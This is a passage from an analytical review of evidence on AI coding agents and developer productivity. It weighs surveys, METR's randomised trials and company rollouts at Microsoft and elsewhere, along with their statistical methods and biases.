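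Developers report much larger benefits for themselves than for their teams. In the 2025 survey, 69% of agent users said agents had increased their productivity, but only 17% said agents had improved team collaboration. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found a similar split that summer. More than 80% of its respondents reported higher productivity (TechTarget, 2025), but Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) warns that such local gains are "often lost to downstream chaos". Harvey (2025) adds in *DORA 2025* that AI improves the flow of changes but often makes the software less stable.

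Google calls AI an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. This is plausible, but it can explain almost any result, because a team that gains nothing can always be described as badly organised. A DORA report from May 2026 more specifically describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by a rise, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). So a survey taken during the dip could find a loss at a company that later gains.

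Some of the later problems arise in code review. Teams described pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability in an October 2026 report by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026). A developer who finishes a change sooner may honestly report a gain even if a colleague spends the afternoon checking it.

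### What managers report

Managers are further from the code, but they see whole teams. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* surveyed 334 product and engineering leaders in the second quarter of 2026. Among those at director level or above, 25% said more than a quarter of their teams had at least doubled their productivity, while 30% of respondents said team productivity had fallen. The summary by Ververs and colleagues makes the first figure sound larger than it is because it refers to whole organisations. A director with 20 teams would be included in that 25% if six teams had doubled their productivity and the other 14 had gained nothing.

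The survey's figures for individual engineers are more modest. About 80% of them gained an average of 3%, and the other 20% gained an average of 55%. The overall average is therefore

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 55% ≈ 13%,

and about four-fifths of it comes from one-fifth of the engineers.

McKinsey attributes the successful organisations' results to changes in how people worked. Where companies had built AI into their processes and redesigned people's roles, 40% of respondents were in the top group, compared with 27% where roles had stayed the same and 17% where companies had only tried out some tools. McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, so this explanation suits its business. The unflattering 30% figure does too, because companies with falling productivity are potential clients. The causation may also run the other way, since a company has more reason to redesign roles once the tools have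 proved useful.

In a survey by McKinsey's competitor Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2025), 442 respondents estimated the effect of generative AI on productivity among active users. About 70% put the gain between 6% and 25%, and only one reported a loss. Asking about active users favours a positive result, whereas McKinsey's question about teams also covers the colleagues who review the extra code. BCG also offered nine sizes of improvement but only one option for a decline, which may have suggested that improvement was the normal answer.

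### Why self-reports may be wrong

Atlassian, which sells project-management software, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28% noticed less friction in their work than before AI. METR's respondents, by contrast, remembered their gains growing over much the same period. The sizes of the reported gains are also hard to reconcile. Saving ten hours of a 40-hour week means doing 40 hours' work in 30, or working 1.33 times as fast, while someone whose productivity had doubled would save 20 hours.

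METR's respondents were probably keener on AI than Atlassian's, and half of them regularly used Claude Code. This could explain why the two surveys' figures differ, but not why Atlassian's own figures fell. Atlassian's sample or questions may have changed. Or developers may have lost their point of comparison. In the first months with an agent, they remember how long a database change used to take by hand. A year later, they may be used to the faster pace and no longer think of the difference as time saved.

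Forgetting could also push estimates up. A developer who has not written a test suite by hand for a year may remember the job as slower than it was. If a task only became worth attempting with AI, the developer has no memory of doing it by hand to base an estimate on.

Developers can also easily leave out waiting time when they estimate what an agent saved. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes writing instructions, 30 minutes waiting in short stretches, and 20 minutes checking and correcting the result. The task takes 65 minutes, but the developer was busy for only 35 and may sincerely report that the agent saved nearly half the time. Much of that saving is real if the developer did other useful work while waiting, but if they only glanced at messages, the task just took five minutes longer.

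Employers' expectations add pressure to report gains. According to Bain's *The rise of the AI development life cycle*, executives in 2024 projected productivity gains of 20% to 30% in software development, and many now expect fivefold to tenfold improvements over the coming years. Bain, a consultancy, has an interest in such ambitions, but McKinsey also found companies that put AI goals in performance reviews. Developers at those companies have a reason to report gains, and managers who paid for the tools have a reason to believe them. Anonymous surveys do more to reduce the developers' bias than the managers'.

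Finally, the people who answer surveys are rarely typical. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR suspects that they had thought about AI more than most or held unusual views. It paid about 70% of participants, which may have attracted some people with weaker opinions. JetBrains weighted the 24,534 responses for its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) by region, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products, but says its own customers may still have been more likely to respond. Weighting can correct the proportion of customers in a sample, but it can't correct for unusual enthusiasm among the customers who responded.

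METR notes that surveys usually report larger gains than experiments do, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when agents were much better. METR knows of only one study that measured both belief and performance in the same people, its own trial of early-2025 tools. The error in people's estimates could be smaller or larger with current agents, so it would be a mistake to correct every survey by subtracting a fixed amount.

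### Different measures of productivity

Even accurate answers would be hard to compare, because "productivity" can mean many things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed academic papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants published since 2023, leaving out studies that only tested students or ran automatic benchmarks. It found 187 different markers, such as the time to finish a task, the number of commits, or a developer's own sense of progress, for productivity or something close to it. A typical study used about five. Researchers measured even task time in several ways, including with a clock, on a rating scale, as an estimated percentage and through interviews.

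At the online shop, for instance, a developer might finish each assigned task in half the time and enjoy the work more, while colleagues spend longer on reviews and the shop issues the same number of releases. A study of task times would find a large gain, a survey of job satisfaction a smaller one, and a count of releases none. If a survey asked only whether productivity had improved, each respondent would have to decide which of these to consider. In JetBrains' 2025 survey, 66% of developers did not believe, or were not sure, that current metrics reflected their real contribution.

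Wittig and colleagues found the studies too different to combine into one average effect. Results based on people's perceptions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative findings. This fits the suspicion that developers overestimate their gains but does not prove it, because the studies that asked for opinions often covered different tasks, tools and people from those that measured performance.

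## Randomised experiments on developer speed

A randomised experiment measures how long comparable work takes without AI, which survey respondents have to imagine. Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI alike on average in everything but the tool, so any difference in speed larger than chance would produce comes from the tool. However, these experiments take months to run, and most of the results concern tools that developers have since replaced.

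### Trials of autocomplete

Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code that language models train on. The participants could also see the tests that their program had to pass.

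Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers accounted for most of the 26% gain in completed tasks, and senior developers who knew their codebase had little or no measurable gain. The effect also varied by employer. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose 13–22% at Microsoft and 8–9% at Accenture.

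Counting pull requests can overstate AI's effect on speed, because a developer with AI may split the same work into more of them. Becker and colleagues at METR therefore measured how long each task took, in a trial where developers described the task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues to work on, split up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each issue.

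When AI was allowed on an issue, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of these issues and its chat on 48%, so the trial tested interactive agents, though very early ones. On the remaining issues, they could use search engines but no generative AI. The developers recorded their screens, put each finished change through the project's normal review, and reported how long they had worked on it before and after the review.

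The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed issues took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The true effect for these developers could have been anywhere from almost nothing to a large slowdown, but a speed-up is unlikely.

The 19% is not a simple comparison of averages. By chance, the AI-allowed issues were somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the raw averages differ by 34%. To correct for this, METR fitted the equation

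log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error,

where T is the time an issue took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. For two issues with the same forecast, everything on the right except β and the error is identical, so the expected times differ by a factor of e^β. A β of 0.174 gives e^0.174 ≈ 1.19, or 19% longer.

Before the work, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that AI had cut it by 20%. METR also asked outside experts, and economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. If an issue takes an hour without AI, the developers' forecast implies 46 minutes with AI, their later estimate 48, and the measured result 71.

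The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could tell long issues from short ones. But they did each issue only once. If a bug took 71 minutes with AI and would have taken an hour without it, the developer had little chance of noticing the slowdown.

### Why AI slowed them down

METR's staff labelled what the developers were doing in a sample of the screen recordings. When AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output (4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned it up (9%), and they were idle a little more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then deleted everything and did it by hand.

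METR considered 21 possible explanations and found support for five. One is over-optimism, which explains why developers kept using AI even though it slowed them down and they were free to stop. The other four are that the developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and a lot of relevant knowledge was not written down. For instance, the AI had no information that one odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it.

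The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the developers had done often. One developer said of code he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone commits) for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours more without AI. This fits with the small gains of senior developers in the Copilot trials, although METR warns that its subgroups are too small for firm conclusions.

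It is unclear whether inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that real skill takes longer to acquire. After publication, however, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him brings the speed-up for this experienced group down to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether more experience helps.

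The developers may also have gained something other than speed from AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use it, which might mean that they did more thorough jobs, but the difference could be chance, and more code is not necessarily more work done. Those who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. It is more plausible that AI made the work more comfortable. Some developers found the work less effortful with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A person might reasonably accept spending ten more minutes on an hour's work if it was less tiring.

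Mismeasurement is unlikely to explain the slowdown. For issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports. METR found only three instances of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

The small number of developers is a more serious limitation. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a blog post, models how the result might change if the trial were repeated with different people and projects. It assumes that results would vary as much as they typically do between medical or economic trials of the same question. Under that assumption, the chance that AI slowed developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. In one version, based on economic trials, a repeat could plausibly find anything from 2.4 times faster to 2.8 times slower. Nearly all of the width of that range comes from the assumption, because a single trial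 contains no information about how much trials differ. The estimate for METR's own 16 developers hardly changes. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to programmers in general, which METR also warns against, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that these developers were slower.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, as tools such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the method. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. The developers again described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI, but they were now paid $50 an hour.

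| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For a task that takes an hour by hand, the new estimates are 49 minutes for the returning developers and 58 for the newcomers. Both intervals include zero, so neither speed-up is statistically significant by the usual standard. The large swing from +19% to −18% rests on only ten people, and the two intervals overlap slightly. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, complains that people were already citing the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure leaves out the 47 newcomers, and METR itself warned about the data.

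METR (2026) thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. The more cautious wording fits the intervals better.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

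The main problem was a selection effect, because developers who refused to work without AI did not join. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join also said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will understate its benefit.

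Suppose the developers at the online shop have 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. On 70 of them AI saves 5% of the time, and on the other 30 it saves 60%. The true saving is

(70 × 5% + 30 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 21.5%.

Now suppose that the developers withhold 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial covers the remaining 80 and finds a saving of

(70 × 5% + 10 × 60%) ÷ 80 ≈ 12%.

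The random draw works for those 80 tasks, and 12% is the right answer for them. But the trial leaves out tasks on which AI would have saved 12 of the total 21.5 hours. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the 12% estimate more precise but no closer to the 21.5% saving across all tasks. The trial would also underestimate the saving if the developers who gain most from AI didn't take part.

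METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound for this reason. This assumes that developers know where AI helps them, which the first trial gives reason to doubt, since its participants got even the direction of the effect wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, offers some support for METR's assumption. It finds a speed-up of 6% across the whole trial, 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. That gap is much smaller than in the example above, but developers may not have submitted the tasks where AI would have helped most.

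TFD also calculates what the speed-up would be if half of the developers and tasks were missing from the data and resembled those in the trial that gained the most. This raises the speed-up to about 20%. The assumptions deliberately favour a large gain, and TFD does not offer the figure as a best guess, so it is more useful for showing how much selection could matter than as an estimate.

Lower pay makes the refusals harder to interpret. A developer might put up with tedious manual work for $150 an hour but not for $50. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it cut the pay at the same time as the tools improved, so the trial cannot separate the two effects.

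Some developers also failed to finish tasks after these had been randomly assigned, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. If people give up on the longest tasks without AI, working without AI will look faster than it is. Others said that the quality of their finished work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. If so, the trial is comparing the time taken to produce different work.

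When developers work on something else while an agent runs, the waiting time distorts trials as well as surveys. Counting it makes the agent look slow even though the developer also got other work done, and leaving it out ignores any time lost switching between tasks. METR thought this was a serious problem only for developers who run several agents at once, but those are the developers whose gains it would most like to measure.

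### Other ways to measure speed

METR lists six alternatives. Only the first three in the table below are randomised experiments with developers.

| Design | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly at higher pay | More developers may agree to work without AI and submit all their tasks | A few unusual days may not resemble ordinary work |
| Random assignment of whole developers instead of tasks | Nobody has to decide task by task what to withhold | Keen users may refuse to join at all, and the estimate is less precise |
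| One fixed task for everybody | Participants cannot choose tasks that suit them | The task may be unlike their usual work |
| Records of ordinary work, such as commits and transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI | The records do not show the same work without AI |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | They can include people who would refuse a trial | People may misjudge their own speed |
| Automatic tests of agents on set tasks | They need no developers and are easy to repeat | An agent's success alone does not show how much faster a person works with it |

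Randomly assigning each developer to work either with or without AI gives a less precise estimate because developers differ so much in speed. In METR's trials, most developers worked both ways, so a fast programmer contributed to both sides of the comparison. If METR had instead randomly split the 57 developers into groups of 28 and 29, a few unusually fast people in either group could have hidden the effect of AI or created a false one. This design would also make it harder to recruit the developers METR most wants to study, since someone who will not do half their work without AI is even less likely to accept an assignment that might rule out AI for the whole trial.

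Higher pay and shorter trials directly address developers' reluctance to work without AI, but they become expensive as agents improve. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without, METR has to pay for 20 hours of work the developer considers pointless.

METR used a questionnaire in its survey of technical workers, and in November 2026 it published a pilot of the fixed-task design, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time to shorten the running time of the same script, which gives an AI model additional training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

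This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody can withhold a task, and counting only active human time removes the doubt about how to treat waiting. However, it compares one model with another, so the result does not show how either group would have done without AI, or whether Opus 4.6 had already made people faster. The task also suits agents unusually well because a clock shows immediately whether each change has helped, whereas work on a ten-year-old project with unwritten rules has no such measure.

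### Experiments with agents since 2025

Few other experiments have tested agents. The large workplace trials of Copilot examined completion or chat tools. In May 2026 Quispe and Xu wrote that the same was true of every study they reviewed. That is slightly too strong, because their review includes METR's first trial, where developers used Cursor's agent on more than half of the AI-allowed issues.

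Field experiments have also had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews trials that randomly gave AI tools to developers in their normal jobs, with results ranging from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase. The paper's own estimate of 24% for agents comes from a company rollout without random assignment. In laboratory experiments, developers more often worked faster with AI, though in a few there was no significant difference or developers spent considerable time checking the AI's output. A result that is not significant can still be compatible with a substantial effect. METR's result for new developers, −4%, is not significant, but its interval is compatible with a saving of 15%.

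RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a small experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, the company behind the agent OpenHands. They recruited 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents. Each participant solved some tasks with Copilot and others with OpenHands, in random order. Participants completed 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot, and they completed some data-analysis tasks that required collecting information from websites only with OpenHands.

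Among people who succeeded, the agent also cut active working time by about half. The completion rates are stronger evidence, because the successes with the two tools did not come from the same set of tasks. The agent's main benefit was that people could do the tasks at all. METR's trials could miss this benefit, because timing finished tasks measures only how much faster people do the same work. However, the participants here worked on problems the researchers had set, not on code they had known for years.

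*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well students understood and could extend code they had built with AI help. In the first task, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features to it, using only the chatbot.

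On the first task, the agent group was faster and more accurate. Beginners with the agent scored about as well as stronger programmers, which resembles the larger gains for junior developers in the Copilot trials. But the agent group understood their code much less well and were little better at extending it. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent gave students better code to start from, but the students knew less about how it worked, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent group did worse at the extension.

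That last comparison is weaker evidence than the rest, because having the agent affected the quality of the first version. A student who reached a high score with the chatbot was probably a better programmer than one who reached it with the agent. The experiment also used GPT-4.1, which was an old model by the time of publication. The chatbot was much more restricted than an ordinary one, which made the agent's advantage on the first task look larger. At work, a developer would usually still have the agent when extending the code.

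For developers who have to work on agent-written code without help, the lack of a gain on the second task matters more than the time saved on the first. The students seemed aware of this trade-off, as they rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group did but still preferred the agent.

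## Company rollouts followed over time

A company that introduces coding agents can follow thousands of employees for months, which no trial like METR's could afford. It also doesn't have to ask anyone to give up AI. But employees usually choose whether to use the tools, so to measure the effect, researchers have to estimate what the users would have produced without them. Most researchers measure output by counting merged pull requests.

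### Who tried the tools at Microsoft and who kept them

Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026, as the company rolled out two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The engineers had used Copilot inside their editors for years, most recently with an agent mode, so the study measures only what command-line agents add to those older AI tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

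The analysis of who tried an agent covered only Copilot CLI and excluded engineers who could also get Claude Code. Colleagues' use of the tool was the strongest predictor. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than when none had. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this increase would raise a 5% chance of trying the tool that week to about 14%. Engineers whose own manager used it had 82% higher odds. However, engineers in the same part of the company tend to do similar work, and the data cannot show whether they copied each other or took up the tool separately for the same reasons.

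Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as having kept the tool if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. The heaviest users of Copilot in the editor were the most likely to try the new tool. But engineers who had used the editor version at all had 12–15% lower odds of keeping the new tool than those who never had, perhaps because they could go back to the version they knew. Engineers who opened at least two pull requests per week before the rollout had about a third higher odds of both trying and keeping the tool than those who opened none. Seniority made only a small difference, and years at the company made almost none.

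Developers who adopt agents already coded more than other developers, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate how much agents increase output.

### How the 24% was estimated

Murphy-Hill and colleagues took engineers who used either agent in the first week of the rollout and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without the agents. They sampled engineers who never used either agent, split them at random into ten groups and calculated each group's daily average. They then fitted a statistical model to 461 days of data from before the rollout, combining the ten averages so that the result tracked the adopters' output through holidays and busy seasons.

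Suppose the combination was at 40 merged pull requests a day per 100 engineers whenever the adopters were at 50 before the rollout. If the combination is still at 40 afterwards, the model predicts 50 for the adopters. If they merge 62 instead, the estimated effect is 62 ÷ 50 − 1 = 24%.

The real estimate was also 24%, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals for the two periods overlap so much that the drop could be due to chance. In open-source projects that adopted Cursor, by contrast, an early gain had disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues attribute the difference partly to better tools.

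As a check, they repeated the calculation as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1%, with zero well inside the interval, so the model did not produce a gain when there was no rollout. But this check cannot rule out that something else happened to the adopters in January that raised their output. For example, an engineer who starts a large new project after the Christmas break has a good reason to install a new tool that week, and would have merged more pull requests even without it.

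The comparison group also has a weakness because it consists of people who had not used either agent by the end of April. An engineer who moved from coding to design work in February would have merged fewer pull requests and had little reason to try a coding agent. If the group contains many such people, its output falls for reasons unrelated to AI, so the predicted output for adopters is too low and the estimated effect is too high.

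### Busy weeks

Engineers who adopt agents may differ from those who don't, so the study compares each engineer with themselves over time. In weeks when engineers used an agent on three days, they merged 15% more pull requests than in their own weeks without it. In weeks with five or more days of use, they merged 50% more. But an engineer who spends two days at a conference has less time both to use an agent and to merge pull requests. The analysis adjusts for permanent differences between people and for events that affect the whole company, but not for how much each person works in a given week, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the pattern an association.

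By the same method, output among people who used only one agent was 25% higher in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% higher in weeks with Claude Code. This was surprising because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. The researchers suggest that engineers used the two for different tasks, or that Microsoft had fitted its own product better to the way its engineers work. The agents were not assigned at random. Claude Code went to particular divisions and individuals, so the gap is poor evidence about which agent is better, especially since the researchers' employer sells one of them.

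*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) covers 43 weeks of records from 2025 for 16,223 Microsoft engineers who used Copilot in their editors. To account for busy weeks, the study compared weeks in which the same engineer spent similar hours in programming software and in a web browser. In the weeks of heaviest Copilot use, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks without it. At that rate, someone who normally completes two in 20 hours of coding would complete 2.8.

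Heilman and colleagues then tested other explanations for the gain. Use of Copilot in Word, Excel or Teams was barely associated with more pull requests, which suggests that these were not simply weeks when people felt energetic and used more AI of every kind. A deadline driving the whole team is also an unlikely explanation, because colleagues' output rose by only 1–2%. Engineers reviewed more of other people's work in heavy weeks, so they had not just swapped reviewing for writing. They had not split their work into smaller pieces either, since pull requests that touched seven or more files rose the most, by 70%. Leaving out changes to settings and documentation made the gain larger.

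Even after these checks, the link between Copilot use and finished pull requests may partly reflect how much time engineers spend writing code. The measure of use adds up the suggestions Copilot offered, the ones engineers accepted and the questions they asked it, and autocomplete offers suggestions whenever someone types code. An engineer who spends 20 hours writing a feature will therefore record far more use than one who spends 20 hours in the same editor hunting for a bug, and will probably finish more pull requests, even if every suggestion is useless. Controlling for hours doesn't remove this bias. If Copilot lets people finish a task in fewer hours, comparing engineers at equal hours also understates its benefit, because it leaves out the time saved.

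### Comparing whole organisations

Agents can also affect people who don't use them. If adopters open more pull requests, their colleagues have to review them and may write less code. When those colleagues serve as the comparison group, their lower output makes the adopters' gain look larger. Comparing whole organisations avoids this, because the adopting organisation's results include the reviewers' lower output.

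Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago followed the rollout of Cursor's agent, which came out in November 2024. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with eight that did not. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, weekly merges rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, and the rate at which developers reversed merged changes did not rise significantly over the following six months. In a larger group of users, more experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often and were more likely to ask for a plan first. With autocomplete, less experienced developers had accepted more.

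The comparison group had only eight organisations, so a slow quarter at two or three of them could noticeably change the result. The organisations that chose to buy Cursor may also have been about to grow anyway. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, as saying there "isn't yet a single definitive metric" for AI's economic effect on software engineering.

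*Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a later study of 500 companies that Cursor conducted with Sarkar. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average user's weekly messages increased by 44%. Messages about complex tasks grew by 68% and those about simple tasks by 22%. Most of the growth in complex work came in the last six weeks. This is evidence that people trusted better models with harder work, but it measures demand for Cursor, not what the companies produced.

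### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its research and development staff a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity would be measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave researchers access to its records on condition of anonymity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses those records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

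He and colleagues call the site "unusually favorable". The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting the number of users or the amount of use, encouraged experiments and treated skill with AI as a priority. It also had a lot of new code, since its repositories had grown from about 500 to more than 1,000 in two years. A company that limits AI use or mostly maintains old software would probably gain less, so they suggest reading their results as an upper bound, not as an industry average.

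The company reached its target, but not until the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output also more than doubled among the 246 developers who were active throughout, so new recruits don't explain the rise.

Early adopters had been far more productive than others before they used AI, so He and colleagues used difference-in-differences instead of comparing the two groups' output directly. They gave each person a separate starting date and compared them with colleagues whose AI use did not change at that time. Output had been flat in the months before adoption, which makes it less likely that people adopted AI because their output was already rising.

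In the researchers' preferred version, which compares developers within the same calendar month, output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI. It then rose with the number of lines AI had written for that developer so far. By April 2026 this second part came to about 31%, and together they give

1.12 × 1.31 ≈ 1.47,

or 1.46 before rounding. The growth is slow, since each doubling of the accumulated lines goes with only about 1.7% more pull requests. A simpler version, which does not compare people within the same month, shows output doubling after nine months of use, but that includes whatever else was raising output across the company.

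The growth could mean that developers get better with practice, that productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster, or that the models improved over the same period. He and colleagues tried to separate practice from better models by looking for jumps after three model releases. They also tested an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an "effect" as large as those after the real releases, so the data can't show which explanation is right. If practice caused the growth, a company starting now will have to wait for most of the gain, but if better models caused it, the company could have much of it from the start.

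Even when adoption is treated as a single step, its estimated average effect depends on the method. The estimate is 42% if the calculation adjusts only for the date of the mandate, and 22% if it compares people within the same month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think the stricter methods underestimate AI's effect, because output rose steeply among both adopters and non-adopters in early 2026, and these methods attribute the shared rise to the time period rather than to AI.

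That defence works only if AI also caused the rise among people with no recorded use. AI may have caused some of that rise, since 36 of the 113 developers who never appeared in the tools' logs had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting those 36 as adopters raises the 42% estimate to about 51%. I would still trust the direction of the effect more than any one of these figures.

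The gain also varied by repository age and by role. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, while the estimate for older ones was 12%, which could be due to chance. Age may not be the reason, since the newer code also uses more modern languages, but the pattern fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed down experts working on large, mature projects. The gain did not differ significantly by seniority among engineers. Managers gained the most, 86%, probably because many of them had written little code before.

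### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Tools | Compared with | Change in pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, 2026 | A prediction based on engineers who used neither | +24% |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot in the editor, 2025 | The same engineer's weeks without it, at equal coding time | +41% in the heaviest weeks |
| Sarkar, as reported by Research-Driven Engineering Leadership | Cursor's agent | Organisations without Cursor | +39% |
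| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, 2024–2026 | The developer's own earlier months, and colleagues in the same month | +12% at adoption, +46% at April 2026 levels of use |

The 41% describes engineers' heaviest weeks, which made up only 22.4% of the total. They did not use Copilot at all in 32.5% of weeks, and the rest were weeks of low use (22.6%), with a gain of 21%, or moderate use (22.5%), with a gain of 39%. If every week counts equally, the average gain is roughly

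0.325 × 0% + 0.226 × 21% + 0.225 × 39% + 0.224 × 41% ≈ 23%.

The 23% is close to the 24% for command-line agents, but it compares Copilot in the editor with no Copilot. The 24% is on top of whatever engineers already gained from Copilot in the editor.

All four studies reach similar conclusions, and they share only some of their weaknesses. A busy week could explain much of the pattern in weekly data, but is unlikely to explain a difference that lasts for months. Slow growth among the comparison organisations could inflate Sarkar's estimate but wouldn't affect the others. A real increase in pull requests is therefore much more likely than not, at least where developers are free to choose when to use the tools. A company might not gain as much by forcing reluctant employees to use them. And 24% more pull requests may not mean 24% more finished software, since Demirer and colleagues found much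 smaller gains in releases than in commits.

### When the measure becomes the target

Once people know their employer is counting pull requests, they can produce more of them without doing more work. A developer at the online shop could split the invoice fix and its test into two pull requests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The objection is most serious for the company with the doubling target, where everyone knew which number the chief technology officer was watching.

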